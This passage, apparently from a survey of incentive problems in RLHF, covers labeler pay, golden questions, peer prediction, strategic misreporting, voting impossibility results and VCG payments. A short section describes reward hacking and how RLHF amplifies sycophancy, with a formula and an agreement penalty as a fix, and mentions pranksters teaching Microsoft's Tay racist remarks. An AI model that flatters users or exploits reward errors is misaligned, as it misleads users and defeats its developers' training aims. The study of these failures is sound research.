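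The company can set the pass mark closer to the quality it wants, but labelers who work at that quality will then sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck, and those who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept this. With $n$ test questions, the company's loss under a pass-or-fail bonus, relative to observing effort directly, shrinks only at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues show that the loss shrinks faster, like $1/n$, when pay is proportional to measured quality. Going from 100 to 400 test questions would cut the loss by about three-quarters under proportional pay, and by a bit more than half under a pass-or-fail bonus.

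The choice of test questions also matters. Liu and colleagues' golden-questions paper recommends questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They select the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's prediction matched the human label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. They then compared these questions with the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, in an experiment with 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific. Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining work than those who missed one, and this gap was larger than the one for attention checks. This is evidence that golden questions are better at identifying careful annotators, but not that a bonus makes careless ones try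 harder.

Test questions are riskier when labelers are stakeholders. An answer marked wrong may be an honest minority opinion, and a bonus for agreeing with the reward model would encourage dissenters to hide their views. Choosing questions on which nearly everyone agrees reduces this danger, but the few who still disagree may be the people a developer most needs to hear from.

Companies can also pay labelers for agreeing with one another, an approach called peer prediction. In a scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh, a pair of labelers earn money when they agree on the same comparison and lose money when their answers to different comparisons match. Two labelers who always choose the first response, or who flip coins, earn nothing on average. The InstructGPT labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If answers to different comparisons match half the time, a similar pair working carefully would earn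 about 0.23 per comparison. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the scheme to questions with more than two answers. Honest reporting then pays at least as much as any other equilibrium, and more than answering without looking at the question.

This guarantee assumes that labelers can coordinate only on their judgment of the responses. If they all agree to choose the longer response, they match on every shared comparison and earn about 0.5. Low effort can be a problem with just one labeler, but peer prediction requires at least two, which gives them an opportunity to collude.

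In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) treat effort and truthfulness as separate choices, since a labeler can read carefully and then lie, or answer without reading. They define three properties a payment scheme should have, concerning uninformed answers, truthful reporting and effort. They also propose a scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hoped to prove has all three.

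### Teaching a learner that misreads people

A person who cares about the result and works hard may still do better by not answering literally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing what that reward is.

In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, and only the person knows $\theta$. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. If only the first step counted, the person would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that takes this choice literally learns only that $\theta$ is below 0.5.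 Its average guess is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot concludes that they value both items equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

In total, making one of each gives the person $1 + 50 = 51$, while making only staples gives $92(1-\theta)$ and making only paperclips gives $92\theta$. The person therefore does better by making one of each whenever $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. They act as if they were indifferent even when they aren't, but neither party loses. This is a common-payoff game, meaning the person and the robot receive the same payoff, and a robot that expects this behavior can interpret it correctly.

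A developer can't always know whether people are teaching in this way. Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that in any common-payoff game, taking a teacher literally is at least as good as treating a literal person as a teacher. The argument starts with a literal person and a robot that makes the best use of literal behavior. If the person begins to teach this robot, the shared payoff rises or stays the same. If the person stays literal and the robot begins to look for lessons, the payoff falls or stays the same, because the robot was already responding to the person as well as possible.

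Milli and Dragan then tested this on data from 60 participants who had moved through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. In half of the conditions, participants were asked to teach a learner. Even when participants were trying to teach, a robot that interpreted their moves literally guessed the rewards slightly more accurately than one that expected teaching, but the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, which reduces accuracy more for a robot that expects teaching than for one that doesn't.

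Comparisons raise a similar problem when the developer makes the wrong assumption about how people judge. In tasks with many steps, most methods assume that people prefer whichever sequence collects more total reward. But suppose one clip shows an agent buying a lottery ticket and winning, while another shows it sensibly saving the money. Someone who judges the quality of the decision would choose the saver. An algorithm that assumes people judge totals could then infer that this person doesn't value money much. To get the algorithm to learn their real reward, the person would have to choose the lucky gambler. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that fitting total reward can fail to recover a reward function with the right best policies, even with unlimited comparisons. A model based on regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best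 one, recovers such a function if people judge that way.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tries to change how people answer instead of changing the algorithm. Showing participants the totals or regrets, or training them to judge by one of these, brought their answers close to the assumed model. Rewording the question helped in some settings. However, participants trained in one task did not conform to the model in a new one, possibly because applying the training was too tiring. These experiments concern sequences of actions. Most preference tuning of language models compares single responses, where the different assumptions largely coincide, so the problem is likely to matter more for long conversations and multi-step tasks.

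An algorithm can misread behavior more seriously when it maximizes something other than the user's reward. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, considers a music service that maximizes listening time. A user wants calm music while working but finds it hard to stop listening to singer X. If the user listens to X for 30 minutes on average and to calm music for 10, the service gains nothing by switching to calm music. The user has to refuse X more than two-thirds of the time before calm music yields more listening per suggestion.

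With each refusal, the user gives up some enjoyment now to get better suggestions later. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead, and that the others end up serving the algorithm's objective. One user is enough to create the problem, but other users who really want to hear X make it harder, because the service can't immediately distinguish the two kinds. Adding a signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click that does nothing else, greatly reduces how far ahead a user has to plan.

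### When the payoff is no longer shared

In the office-supply game, acting against one's literal preferences helped both players. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people. The robot maximizes the sum of everyone's rewards, while each person cares only about their own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

Suppose the robot from the office-supply example serves two people, Fay and Gus, who tell it how much they value paperclips. Fay's real value for $\theta$ is 0.6. Gus's is 0.2, and he reports it honestly.

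| Fay's report | The robot makes | Fay's real reward | Gus's real reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 (true) | 90 staples | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| 0.8 | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 90 paperclips | 54 | 18 | 72 |

If Fay were alone, the robot would make 90 paperclips if Fay reported honestly. With Gus involved, Fay can get the same result only by exaggerating, and Gus then loses three times as much as Fay gains.

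This conflict requires at least two people, and they must want different things. Fickinger and colleagues simulated a robot that learns from two people's routes across a grid, where each person's reward depends on three features. The second person cared about the first two features. That person did best by taking their own favorite route when the first person cared only about the first feature, but did better by taking a misleading route when the first person cared only about the third.

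In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can quickly find a misleading route that is approximately the best one, so the difficulty of the calculation does little to prevent manipulation. They suggest learning from actions that have real consequences for the person taking them. Someone who pretends to like a bad route then has to travel it. If people care enough about these consequences, honesty is optimal whatever the robot does with the information. Smaller consequences also help. In plurality voting with three voters and three options, the share of preference profiles that someone can manipulate falls from one-third to one-ninth when voters care as much about the direct consequences of their vote as about the outcome.

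Preference labeling usually lacks this protection, since a labeler who chooses a bad answer doesn't have to use it. Feedback from ordinary use comes closer to providing it, because a user who picks the worse of two answers and continues the conversation from there is at least slightly harmed by the choice.

Fickinger and colleagues also discuss Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. They wanted offensive entertainment, while Microsoft wanted a bot that talked like a normal person. That conflict could have arisen with only one prankster. The pranksters also made the bot worse for other users by sending many extreme messages. This second conflict, between users, would remain even if Microsoft only wanted to please its users.

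### Failures without misreporting

Reward hacking can make a model worse even when no one misreports or skimps on effort. Training finds responses that the reward model overrates, such as the garbled response in the earlier example. This can happen with any number of reward functions, because it requires only an error in the fitted reward and enough optimization to exploit it.

Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users even when they are wrong, is also possible with a single honest labeler. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how tuning can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees with it with probability $p$. In the notation used here, tuning changes this probability by

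$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses that agree, $m_0$ is the same average over responses that don't, and $Z$ is the normalizing constant. The model becomes more sycophantic exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

For example, suppose responses that agree with the user get a reward 0.5 higher than those that don't, and the reference model agrees 30% of the time. The tuned model agrees 54% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Because tuning weights responses exponentially by reward, a few very highly rated responses can also outweigh the rest when the penalty is weak. A model could therefore become more sycophantic even if corrections get a higher reward on average.

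Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears if the reference model is confident enough that it almost never agrees with false beliefs. But this protection weakens as the penalty gets smaller. If the reference model in the example above agrees 1% of the time, the tuned model agrees 3% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ but 60% with $\beta = 0.1$.

In their experiments, rewards often favored agreement, and this changed the model's behavior in every configuration they tested. To correct this, they subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. They set the penalty so that the model agrees no more often than the reference model and otherwise stays as close as possible to the ordinary tuned model.

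Including more people's values doesn't necessarily make a model less sycophantic. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a model can represent a wide range of views across all its conversations while telling each user what that user already believes. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on questions about contested values, both models tended to shift toward the user's view, often without giving good reasons for the change. A strategyproof rule wouldn't prevent this either, because labelers who like agreement can honestly report that preference.

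### Problems that need several people

Some incentive problems disappear when there is only one person. The clearest is that a person's report can harm other people. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one labeler's lie destroys nearly all of the welfare. If that labeler had been the only one, an honest report would have gotten them the same response.

The incentive to rank a rival response below its real place also requires other voters. A lone labeler's favorite response already gets the highest reward because it wins all its comparisons, apart from random errors. With a KL penalty, the labeler could still gain by understating the value of the other responses, but for the same reason as the novelist.

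A group that overstates its size takes influence from any other groups. If it is the only group, overstating its size only weakens the KL penalty.

Collusion needs at least two people, and it can succeed where individual lies fail. In the earlier Borda example, only a coordinated group could change the winner. A rule that gives individuals no reason to lie may therefore still be vulnerable to collusion.

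The impossibility theorems of voting theory also matter only when people disagree. They show that, under broad conditions, the rules that nobody can manipulate are unattractive, such as letting one person decide everything. With only one stakeholder, the developer wants that person to decide.

| Problem | Is one party enough? | Cause | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exaggerating to weaken the KL penalty | Yes | The person doesn't bear the penalty | Charge for the divergence, or agree on $\beta$ |
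| Low-effort labeling | Yes | Careful work costs the labeler time | Test questions, consistency checks, pay for quality |
| Answering to correct a misreading | Yes | The algorithm assumes the wrong model of behavior | Better assumptions, training for labelers, clearer signals |
| Reward hacking | Yes, without misreporting | The reward model overrates some responses | Better data, a stronger KL penalty |
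| Sycophancy | Yes, without misreporting | The fitted reward favors agreement | A penalty for agreement |
| Harming others through one's report | No | One objective combines conflicting rewards | Payments, limits on influence, reports with real consequences |
| Ranking a rival too low | No | A response's score depends on its rivals | A rule that is harder to manipulate |
| Overstating a group's size at others' expense | No | Larger groups get more weight | Membership checks, payments |
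| Collusion | No | A group can change results that individuals can't | Rules that also protect against groups |
| Lack of an attractive strategyproof rule | No | People can have almost any conflicting preferences | Payments, restrictions on preferences, approximate strategyproofness |

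## What truthful reporting costs

A developer can always make lying pointless by ignoring everyone's reports, or by obeying one person and ignoring the rest. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, under broad conditions, a developer can do little else to rule out lying in a vote. To get honest reports from several stakeholders, a developer therefore has to give something up, often the compromise that most of them would have accepted.

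### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and pick a single winner. If at least three options can win and the rule is strategyproof, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favorite among the options that can win.

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option. With three or more options, a voter can gain by ranking a strong rival low, as the majority did in the Borda example.

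The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* covers the best-known exception, in which the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options nearer to their own ideal. Finally, the theorem assumes that the rule cannot charge anyone for their influence.

Using chance to pick the winner gives only limited help. In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that turn rankings into a lottery over the options. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind amounts to drawing a simpler rule at random, with probabilities fixed in advance. Each simpler rule either depends on only one voter's ranking or allows only two particular options to win. If the developer also requires that an option win whenever everyone ranks it first, the only rule left is random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and picks that voter's favorite.

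Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a voter's ranking matters only if the rule draws that voter, and in that case the voter does best by naming their real favorite. In the earlier medical example, it produces the blunt response A 60% of the time and the cautious response C 40% of the time, but never the compromise B, because B is nobody's first choice. The weighted sum of rewards averages 0.52, compared with 0.56 for B and 0.60 for A.

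### The bound for RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues carry the impossibility over to RLHF. Let $W(\pi)$ be the average of the labelers' real rewards under policy $\pi$, on a scale where a labeler's favorite response is worth 1. They prove that with $k$ labelers, the policy $\hat\pi$ learned by any strategyproof method satisfies, in the worst case,

$$W(\pi^{\text{best}}) - \mathbb{E}[W(\hat\pi)] \;\ge\; \frac{k-1}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[W(\hat\pi)]}{W(\pi^{\text{best}})} \;\le\; \frac1k.$$

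With two labelers, the method may achieve only half of the best possible welfare, and with ten labelers only a tenth.

Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favorite response, which gives that labeler a reward of 1 and the others 0. A compromise response gives everyone 0.99. The average reward is then 0.99 for the compromise and 0.1 for each favorite. A dictatorship and a random dictatorship both always choose one of the favorites, so they achieve only about a tenth of the average reward that the compromise would.

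The proof for RLHF methods that always choose a single response builds a voting rule from the method. It assumes at least four responses, each with its own feature, so that a labeler can have any reward function. The voting rule converts each voter's ranking into rewards: 1 for the first choice, slightly less than 1 for the second, and almost 0 for the rest. It then runs the RLHF method on these rewards and declares the resulting response the winner. A voter who could gain by lying about their ranking could also gain by misreporting their rewards under the RLHF method, so if the method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too.

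Suppose the method always did better than the bound. The voting rule could not then be a dictatorship, because the dictator's favorite might be everyone else's last choice while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. Choosing the dictator's favorite would give an average reward of about $1/k$ when nearly 1 was available. The rule also could not be limited to two possible winners, because if all the voters agreed and ranked those two third or lower, the method would lose nearly all the available reward. The rule would therefore be strategyproof, have at least three possible winners and have no dictator, which contradicts the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

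Labelers' comparisons are noisy and a tuned model picks its responses at random, so a theorem about real RLHF methods has to cover lotteries. Gibbard's 1977 theorem mostly fits. Among the rules it allows, a dictatorship never produces the compromise in the ten-labeler example, and a rule limited to two fixed responses will rarely include it if there are many possible compromises. But the theorem also allows one-person rules that are not dictatorships. A developer could draw one labeler at random and flip a coin between that labeler's top two responses. This rule is strategyproof and produces the compromise half the time. A worst case for this rule would require labelers to rank more private favorites ahead of the compromise.

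A bigger difficulty is that the 1977 theorem covers rules that use only rankings, while RLHF reports also reveal how strongly people prefer one response to another. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that nobody has yet explicitly described all strategyproof rules for people who maximize expected utility, even with finitely many options.

A more direct argument also gives the $1/k$ bound on the welfare ratio and avoids both difficulties. Suppose each labeler values only one response, and no two labelers value the same one. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the tuned model produces labeler $i$'s response. Labeler $i$ wants $p_i$ to be as high as possible, whether the response is worth 1 to them or 0.001. Under a strategyproof method, $p_i$ therefore can't depend on the size of the reward that labeler $i$ reports. If it did, a labeler with a small reward could raise $p_i$ by exaggerating it,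 or one with a large reward could do so by understating it.

Suppose everyone's reward starts at 0.001. The probabilities of the labelers' responses add up to at most 1, so at least one of the $k$ labelers, say Jo, has a response with probability $1/k$ or less. If Jo's real reward rises to 1 and Jo reports it honestly, that probability doesn't change. The best policy would always produce Jo's response, for a total reward of 1, but the method achieves at most $1/k$ plus 0.001. This argument relies on some people's rewards being much larger than others', so it doesn't apply if the developer rescales everyone's rewards to the same maximum.

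No better general bound is possible if rewards can't be negative. Under a random dictatorship with equal probabilities, each labeler has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favorite response and otherwise gets at least zero. Each labeler's expected reward is therefore at least $1/k$ of the most that any policy could give them, and the same is true for the group as a whole.

All of this concerns the worst case over every possible population. Kleine Buening and colleagues' median-based method produces a nearly optimal policy when there are many labelers and comparisons, but it needs further assumptions and is only approximately strategyproof.

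### When not every preference is possible

The impossibility theorems assume that voters may rank the options in any order. This assumption is strong for a model that makes thousands of separate decisions, because a person's opinion of the whole model depends on their opinions of the individual decisions. Wojtowicz and colleagues work out what strategyproof rules can do when preferences have this structure.

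In their framework, a model faces queries, each a prompt with two possible responses. For query $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two responses' features, first minus second. Person $n$ gains $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n$ if the model picks the first response instead of the second, where $\theta_n$ lists the weights that person puts on the features. A model with weights $\theta$ picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)$. Person $n$'s welfare, compared with a model that flips a coin on every query, is then

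$$U_n(\theta) = \theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta), \qquad \psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Wojtowicz and colleagues call $\psi(\theta)$ the model's impact. It measures how much more of each feature the model delivers, on average across queries, than coin-flipping would. Two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone, even if they decide individual queries differently.

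Suppose two queries are equally common. One offers a short and a long answer that are equally cautious, and the other offers a cautious and a bold answer of equal length. Hana puts a weight of 2 on brevity and −1 on caution, while Ivo puts −1 on brevity and 3 on caution. A model that picks the short answer 90% of the time and the cautious one 30% of the time has an impact of $\tfrac12\times0.4 = 0.2$ on brevity and $\tfrac12\times(-0.2) = -0.1$ on caution. Hana's welfare is $2\times0.2+1\times0.1 = 0.5$. Ivo's is $-0.2-0.3=-0.5$, so he would be better off if the model chose between the answers by coin flip.

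The possible impacts in this example form a square, with each coordinate between −0.25 and 0.25. The four corners correspond to the models that always decide each query the same way. With more queries and features, the square becomes a many-sided shape called a zonotope, which is still convex and symmetric around zero. The impact of each person's ideal model is at a corner, and every impact inside the shape corresponds to some set of model weights.

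A voter can normally rank four options in 24 ways, but someone whose preferences add up across the two queries can rank these four models in only eight. If Hana likes short, bold answers best, for example, she must like long, cautious ones least. Because most rankings are excluded, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, and rules without a dictator become possible.

### Menus and votes

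Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a general test for strategyproofness from Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A participant's menu is the set of all impacts they could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each participant their favorite impact on their menu.

Participants can't change their own menus by lying, because a menu depends only on the other people's reports. If a participant gets the best item on their menu by reporting honestly, they can't get anything better by lying. Conversely, if they got a worse item by reporting honestly, they could get a better one with some other report, and the rule would not be strategyproof.

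The rule in the earlier example of the labeler who cared only about brevity fails this test. That labeler could get response $b$ by pretending to dislike caution, so $b$ was on their menu, but an honest report got them $a$. But the test doesn't show how to build a good rule. One outcome has to be the best item on every participant's menu at once, and each menu changes with the others' reports.

One way to meet this requirement is to hold a separate vote on each query. The developer uses each person's report to work out which of the two responses they prefer, ignoring how strongly. Any voting rule works as long as extra votes for a response never make the model less likely to choose it. Examples include a simple majority and a two-thirds requirement for departing from a default. The rule can differ from query to query, so the developer could give doctors more votes on medical questions.

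These rules are strategyproof because a participant's welfare is a sum over queries, and their vote on one query doesn't affect the others. Voting honestly on each query moves every term of the sum in the direction they want. Exaggerating doesn't help, because a mild preference and a strong one both count as one vote.

Random dictatorship is the special case in which the model chooses each response in proportion to its votes, so even small minorities influence what it does. If 3% of participants want a chatbot to answer a request for dangerous information, the model would refuse every time under majority voting but answer 3% of the time under random dictatorship. Many developers would find that unacceptable for dangerous requests, though it might be a fair way to decide how blunt the model should be.

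A developer could implement a random dictatorship literally by tuning a separate model for each participant and drawing one at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can have the same effect on everyone's average welfare. The set of possible impacts is convex, so it contains the average of the participants' ideal impacts, and the developer can find model weights that produce that average.

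For example, suppose 60% of people share Hana's preferences and 40% share Ivo's. The single model picks the short answer 60% of the time and the cautious answer 40%, which requires weights of about 0.41 on brevity and −0.41 on caution. If everyone wanted short answers, the model would have to choose them with certainty. That would require an infinitely large weight, but the developer could get as close to certainty as they liked with a finite one.

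Participants don't need to know each other's chances of being drawn, but the developer must set these chances without using the reports. If the chances depend on how many members a group claims to have, the group can still gain by overstating its size.

### Why a pooled reward is manipulable in one setting but not another

Pooled RLHF can be manipulated when it acts as a Borda count, which Gölz and colleagues find it does without a KL limit. But it is strategyproof in the pairwise setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, where it can be equivalent to a random dictatorship.

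Both results come from the step in the Borda proof that matches predicted to actual win rates. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels that favor the first response to query $z$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted weights. At the minimum of the loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\mu_z - \sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\hat\theta)\big)\,\alpha_z\Big] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\mu_z-\tfrac12\big)\,\alpha_z\Big].$$

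The right-hand side is the impact of a model that answers each query as a randomly chosen labeler would. The fitted model may be wrong about particular queries, but its errors cancel out in the impact, and each person's welfare depends only on the impact.

The results differ because of how the developer uses the fitted rewards. The table shows how often three kinds of model produce each response in the earlier 60/40 example, first when everyone reports honestly and then when the majority, whose real ranking is A over B over C, falsely ranks B last. For the first two models, each pair of responses comes up equally often.

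| Use of the fitted rewards | Honest: A, B, C | Majority lies: A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose within each pair with the fitted probabilities | 40%, 47%, 13% | 40%, 27%, 33% |
| Always choose the higher reward in each pair | 33%, 67%, 0% | 67%, 0%, 33% |
| Write a response, with $\beta = 0.1$ | 5%, 95%, 0% | 93%, 0%, 6% |

The lie hurts the majority in the top row, where C replaces some of B, and helps it in the bottom row, where A replaces B. The two rows have the same fitted rewards and differ only in how the developer uses them.

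The middle row shows that limiting the model to two options at a time isn't enough for strategyproofness. If the majority values A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, the lie raises its average reward from 0.40 to 0.67, because the model turns every small lead in reward into a certain win. Strategyproofness requires the model to choose in proportion to the votes, at least on average.

The result also requires labelers to always choose the response they prefer, and the mix of queries in use to match the mix in training. If the mix differs, the errors no longer cancel. Noisier labelers can gain influence by answering more consistently, by an amount that depends on their reward gap. With a gap of 1, a labeler chooses their preferred response 73% of the time and would more than double their influence on that query by choosing it every time. With a gap of 3, they already choose it 95% of the time and could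 increase their influence by only about a tenth.

This manipulation is fairly harmless, since the labeler is only stating their real preference more firmly. If everyone did it, the result would be the noise-free rule, which is strategyproof, but the developer would lose information about how much people care.

The strategyproof result therefore matters less for chatbots than for systems that make many choices between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney.

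### How much welfare a random dictatorship loses

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship has no worst-case guarantee in their setting. It can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, depending on participants' preferences. This holds for any fixed probabilities of drawing each participant, as long as the social objective counts more than one person.

Hana and Ivo show how this can happen. The next table gives each person's welfare relative to coin-flipping.

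| Model | Hana | Ivo | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hana's ideal: short and bold | 0.75 | −1 | −0.125 |
| Ivo's ideal: long and cautious | −0.75 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Highest average: short and cautious | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Random dictatorship, equal chances | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hana cares more about brevity and Ivo cares more about caution, so both do well if each gives way on the question they care less about. A random dictatorship doesn't produce this compromise because it ignores how much people care. It does no better than flipping coins, and the ratio of the best possible average welfare to the average welfare it achieves is infinite. The same can happen on a larger scale when a small group cares a great deal about something most people mildly oppose.

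Hana and Ivo could both gain by agreeing to misreport together, with Hana asking for cautious answers and Ivo for short ones. But each would do even better by reporting honestly while the other kept the agreement, so strategyproofness for individuals makes the trade hard to sustain.

The infinite ratio is consistent with the guarantee of $1/k$ because the two results measure welfare from different zero points. The guarantee assumes that rewards are never negative, so a labeler whom the rule doesn't draw gets at least zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues set zero at coin-flipping, so when the rule draws Hana, Ivo's loss cancels out her gain. If each person's zero were the worst possible model for them, the best average would be 1.25 and the random dictatorship would average 0.875, or 70% of the best, which is above the half guaranteed for two people. The gap between the two averages is 0.375 on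 either scale.

Losses are smaller when people want similar things. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss that shrinks as people's preferences get closer to the average. They also calculated the loss on four sets of real choices for a random dictatorship in which each person is equally likely to be picked. In the first set, people choose which patient should get a kidney. In the second, 19 stakeholders of a food charity choose who should receive donations. The third is Community Alignment, the choices between chatbot responses described earlier, and the fourth is Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident.

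| Dataset | Average split between the two options | Welfare lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | 83–17 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 80–20 | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 76–24 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 71–29 | 41.8% |

The loss is measured as a share of the highest achievable welfare above coin-flipping. It rises as votes become more evenly split, though four datasets are too few to establish much of a pattern. The loss was larger for the food charity than for chatbot responses, even though the charity's stakeholders agreed more about which features were good. Stakeholders can agree that need and distance both matter but disagree about how to trade them off.

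Random dictatorship gives lower average welfare but spreads it more evenly. In all four datasets, when people's choices were close to deterministic, welfare varied less from person to person under random dictatorship than under the utilitarian optimum or pooled RLHF.

These figures are calculated from fitted preferences, and the fits vary in quality. On choices left out of the fitting, the linear model predicted 88% of choices correctly for kidneys and about 75% for chatbot responses, but only 60% for Moral Machine. Its probabilities for Moral Machine had a worse logarithmic score than predicting 50% every time. Errors in the fitted preferences can make people look more divided than they are, so the 41.8% loss is the least trustworthy of the four and may well be too high.

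## Paying for influence

The impossibility theorems apply to rules that can't charge anyone for influence. A developer who can charge has another option, the VCG payment, which means charging each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else. It is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed the idea between 1961 and 1973.

In Vickrey's version, the highest bidder in an auction wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), an honest bidder wins an item worth 10 to them, pays the second-highest bid of 7 and comes out 3 ahead. A higher bid wouldn't change the price, and a bid below 7 would lose the item. If the best rival bid were 12, the bidder could win by exaggerating, but would then pay more than the item is worth to them. The payment of 7 in the first case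 equals the rival's loss, because the rival would otherwise have gotten an item they valued at 7.

### The two labelers again

The same charge works when everyone shares one outcome. In the example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, labeler 1 gets response $b$ instead of $a$ by pretending to dislike caution. The table adds VCG payments to this example, assuming that both labelers value a unit of reward as much as a unit of money.

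| | Both honest, $a$ wins | Labeler 1 lies, $b$ wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeler 1's real reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1's payment | 0 | 0.5 |
| Labeler 1's net payoff | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Labeler 2's real reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Labeler 2's payment | 0.25 | 0 |
| Labeler 2's net payoff | 0.25 | 0 |

Labeler 2 alone would choose $a$, so an honest labeler 1 doesn't change the outcome and pays nothing. The lie lowers labeler 2's reward by half a unit, and labeler 1 has to pay that amount to gain only a quarter of a unit.

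Labeler 2 pays a quarter despite being honest, because without labeler 2 the developer would have picked $b$ and labeler 1 would have been better off by a quarter. The payment is therefore a price for changing the outcome, and the developer can set it without knowing who is lying.

The general proof is short. The developer picks the response $y$ with the highest total reported reward and charges participant $i$

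$$p_i = \max_z \sum_{j\neq i}\hat r_j(z) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i}\hat r_j(y).$$

Participant $i$'s net payoff is then

$$r_i(y) - p_i = \Big[r_i(y) + \sum_{j\neq i}\hat r_j(y)\Big] - \max_z \sum_{j\neq i}\hat r_j(z).$$

The last term depends only on the other people's reports, so participant $i$ can't affect it. The bracket is the total that the developer maximizes when participant $i$ is honest. An honest report therefore makes the developer choose the response that is best for participant $i$ after payment, whatever the others report. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that researchers who train teams of AI agents use the same formula to reward each agent for its contribution to the team. They use it to make the training signal less noisy, not to prevent lying.

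### Adding the KL penalty

The KL penalty isn't part of any stakeholder's reward. Sun and colleagues therefore use a generalization called the affine maximizer payment, which treats the penalty as if it were one more participant's reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy trained on everyone's reports, and $\pi_{-i}$ the policy the developer would have trained without group $i$. Group $i$ pays

$$p_i = \Big[\sum_{j\ne i}\hat w_j\hat U_j(\pi_{-i}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{-i}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big] - \Big[\sum_{j\ne i}\hat w_j\hat U_j(\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],$$

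where $\hat w_j$ is group $j$'s reported size. The proof is the same as before, with the penalty included among the terms for "everyone else".

The payment rule also discourages groups from lying about their size. A group's real benefit depends on its real size, and its charge depends on the harm to others, which claiming more members doesn't reduce. In the medical example, without the KL penalty, the smaller group of 40 can get the compromise B by claiming 49 members. B is worth a total of 20 to its real members, but switching from A to B harms the larger group by 24, so the smaller group loses 4 after paying. If it claims 73 members, it gets its favorite, C, which is worth 40, but pays 60 and so loses 20.

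An honest group never does worse than if it had stayed out and used the resulting model for free. The developer could still choose the model it would have trained without the group, and it switches to another only if the group's gain covers the loss to the rest of the objective. Sun and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, so an honest group's net payoff is never negative either.

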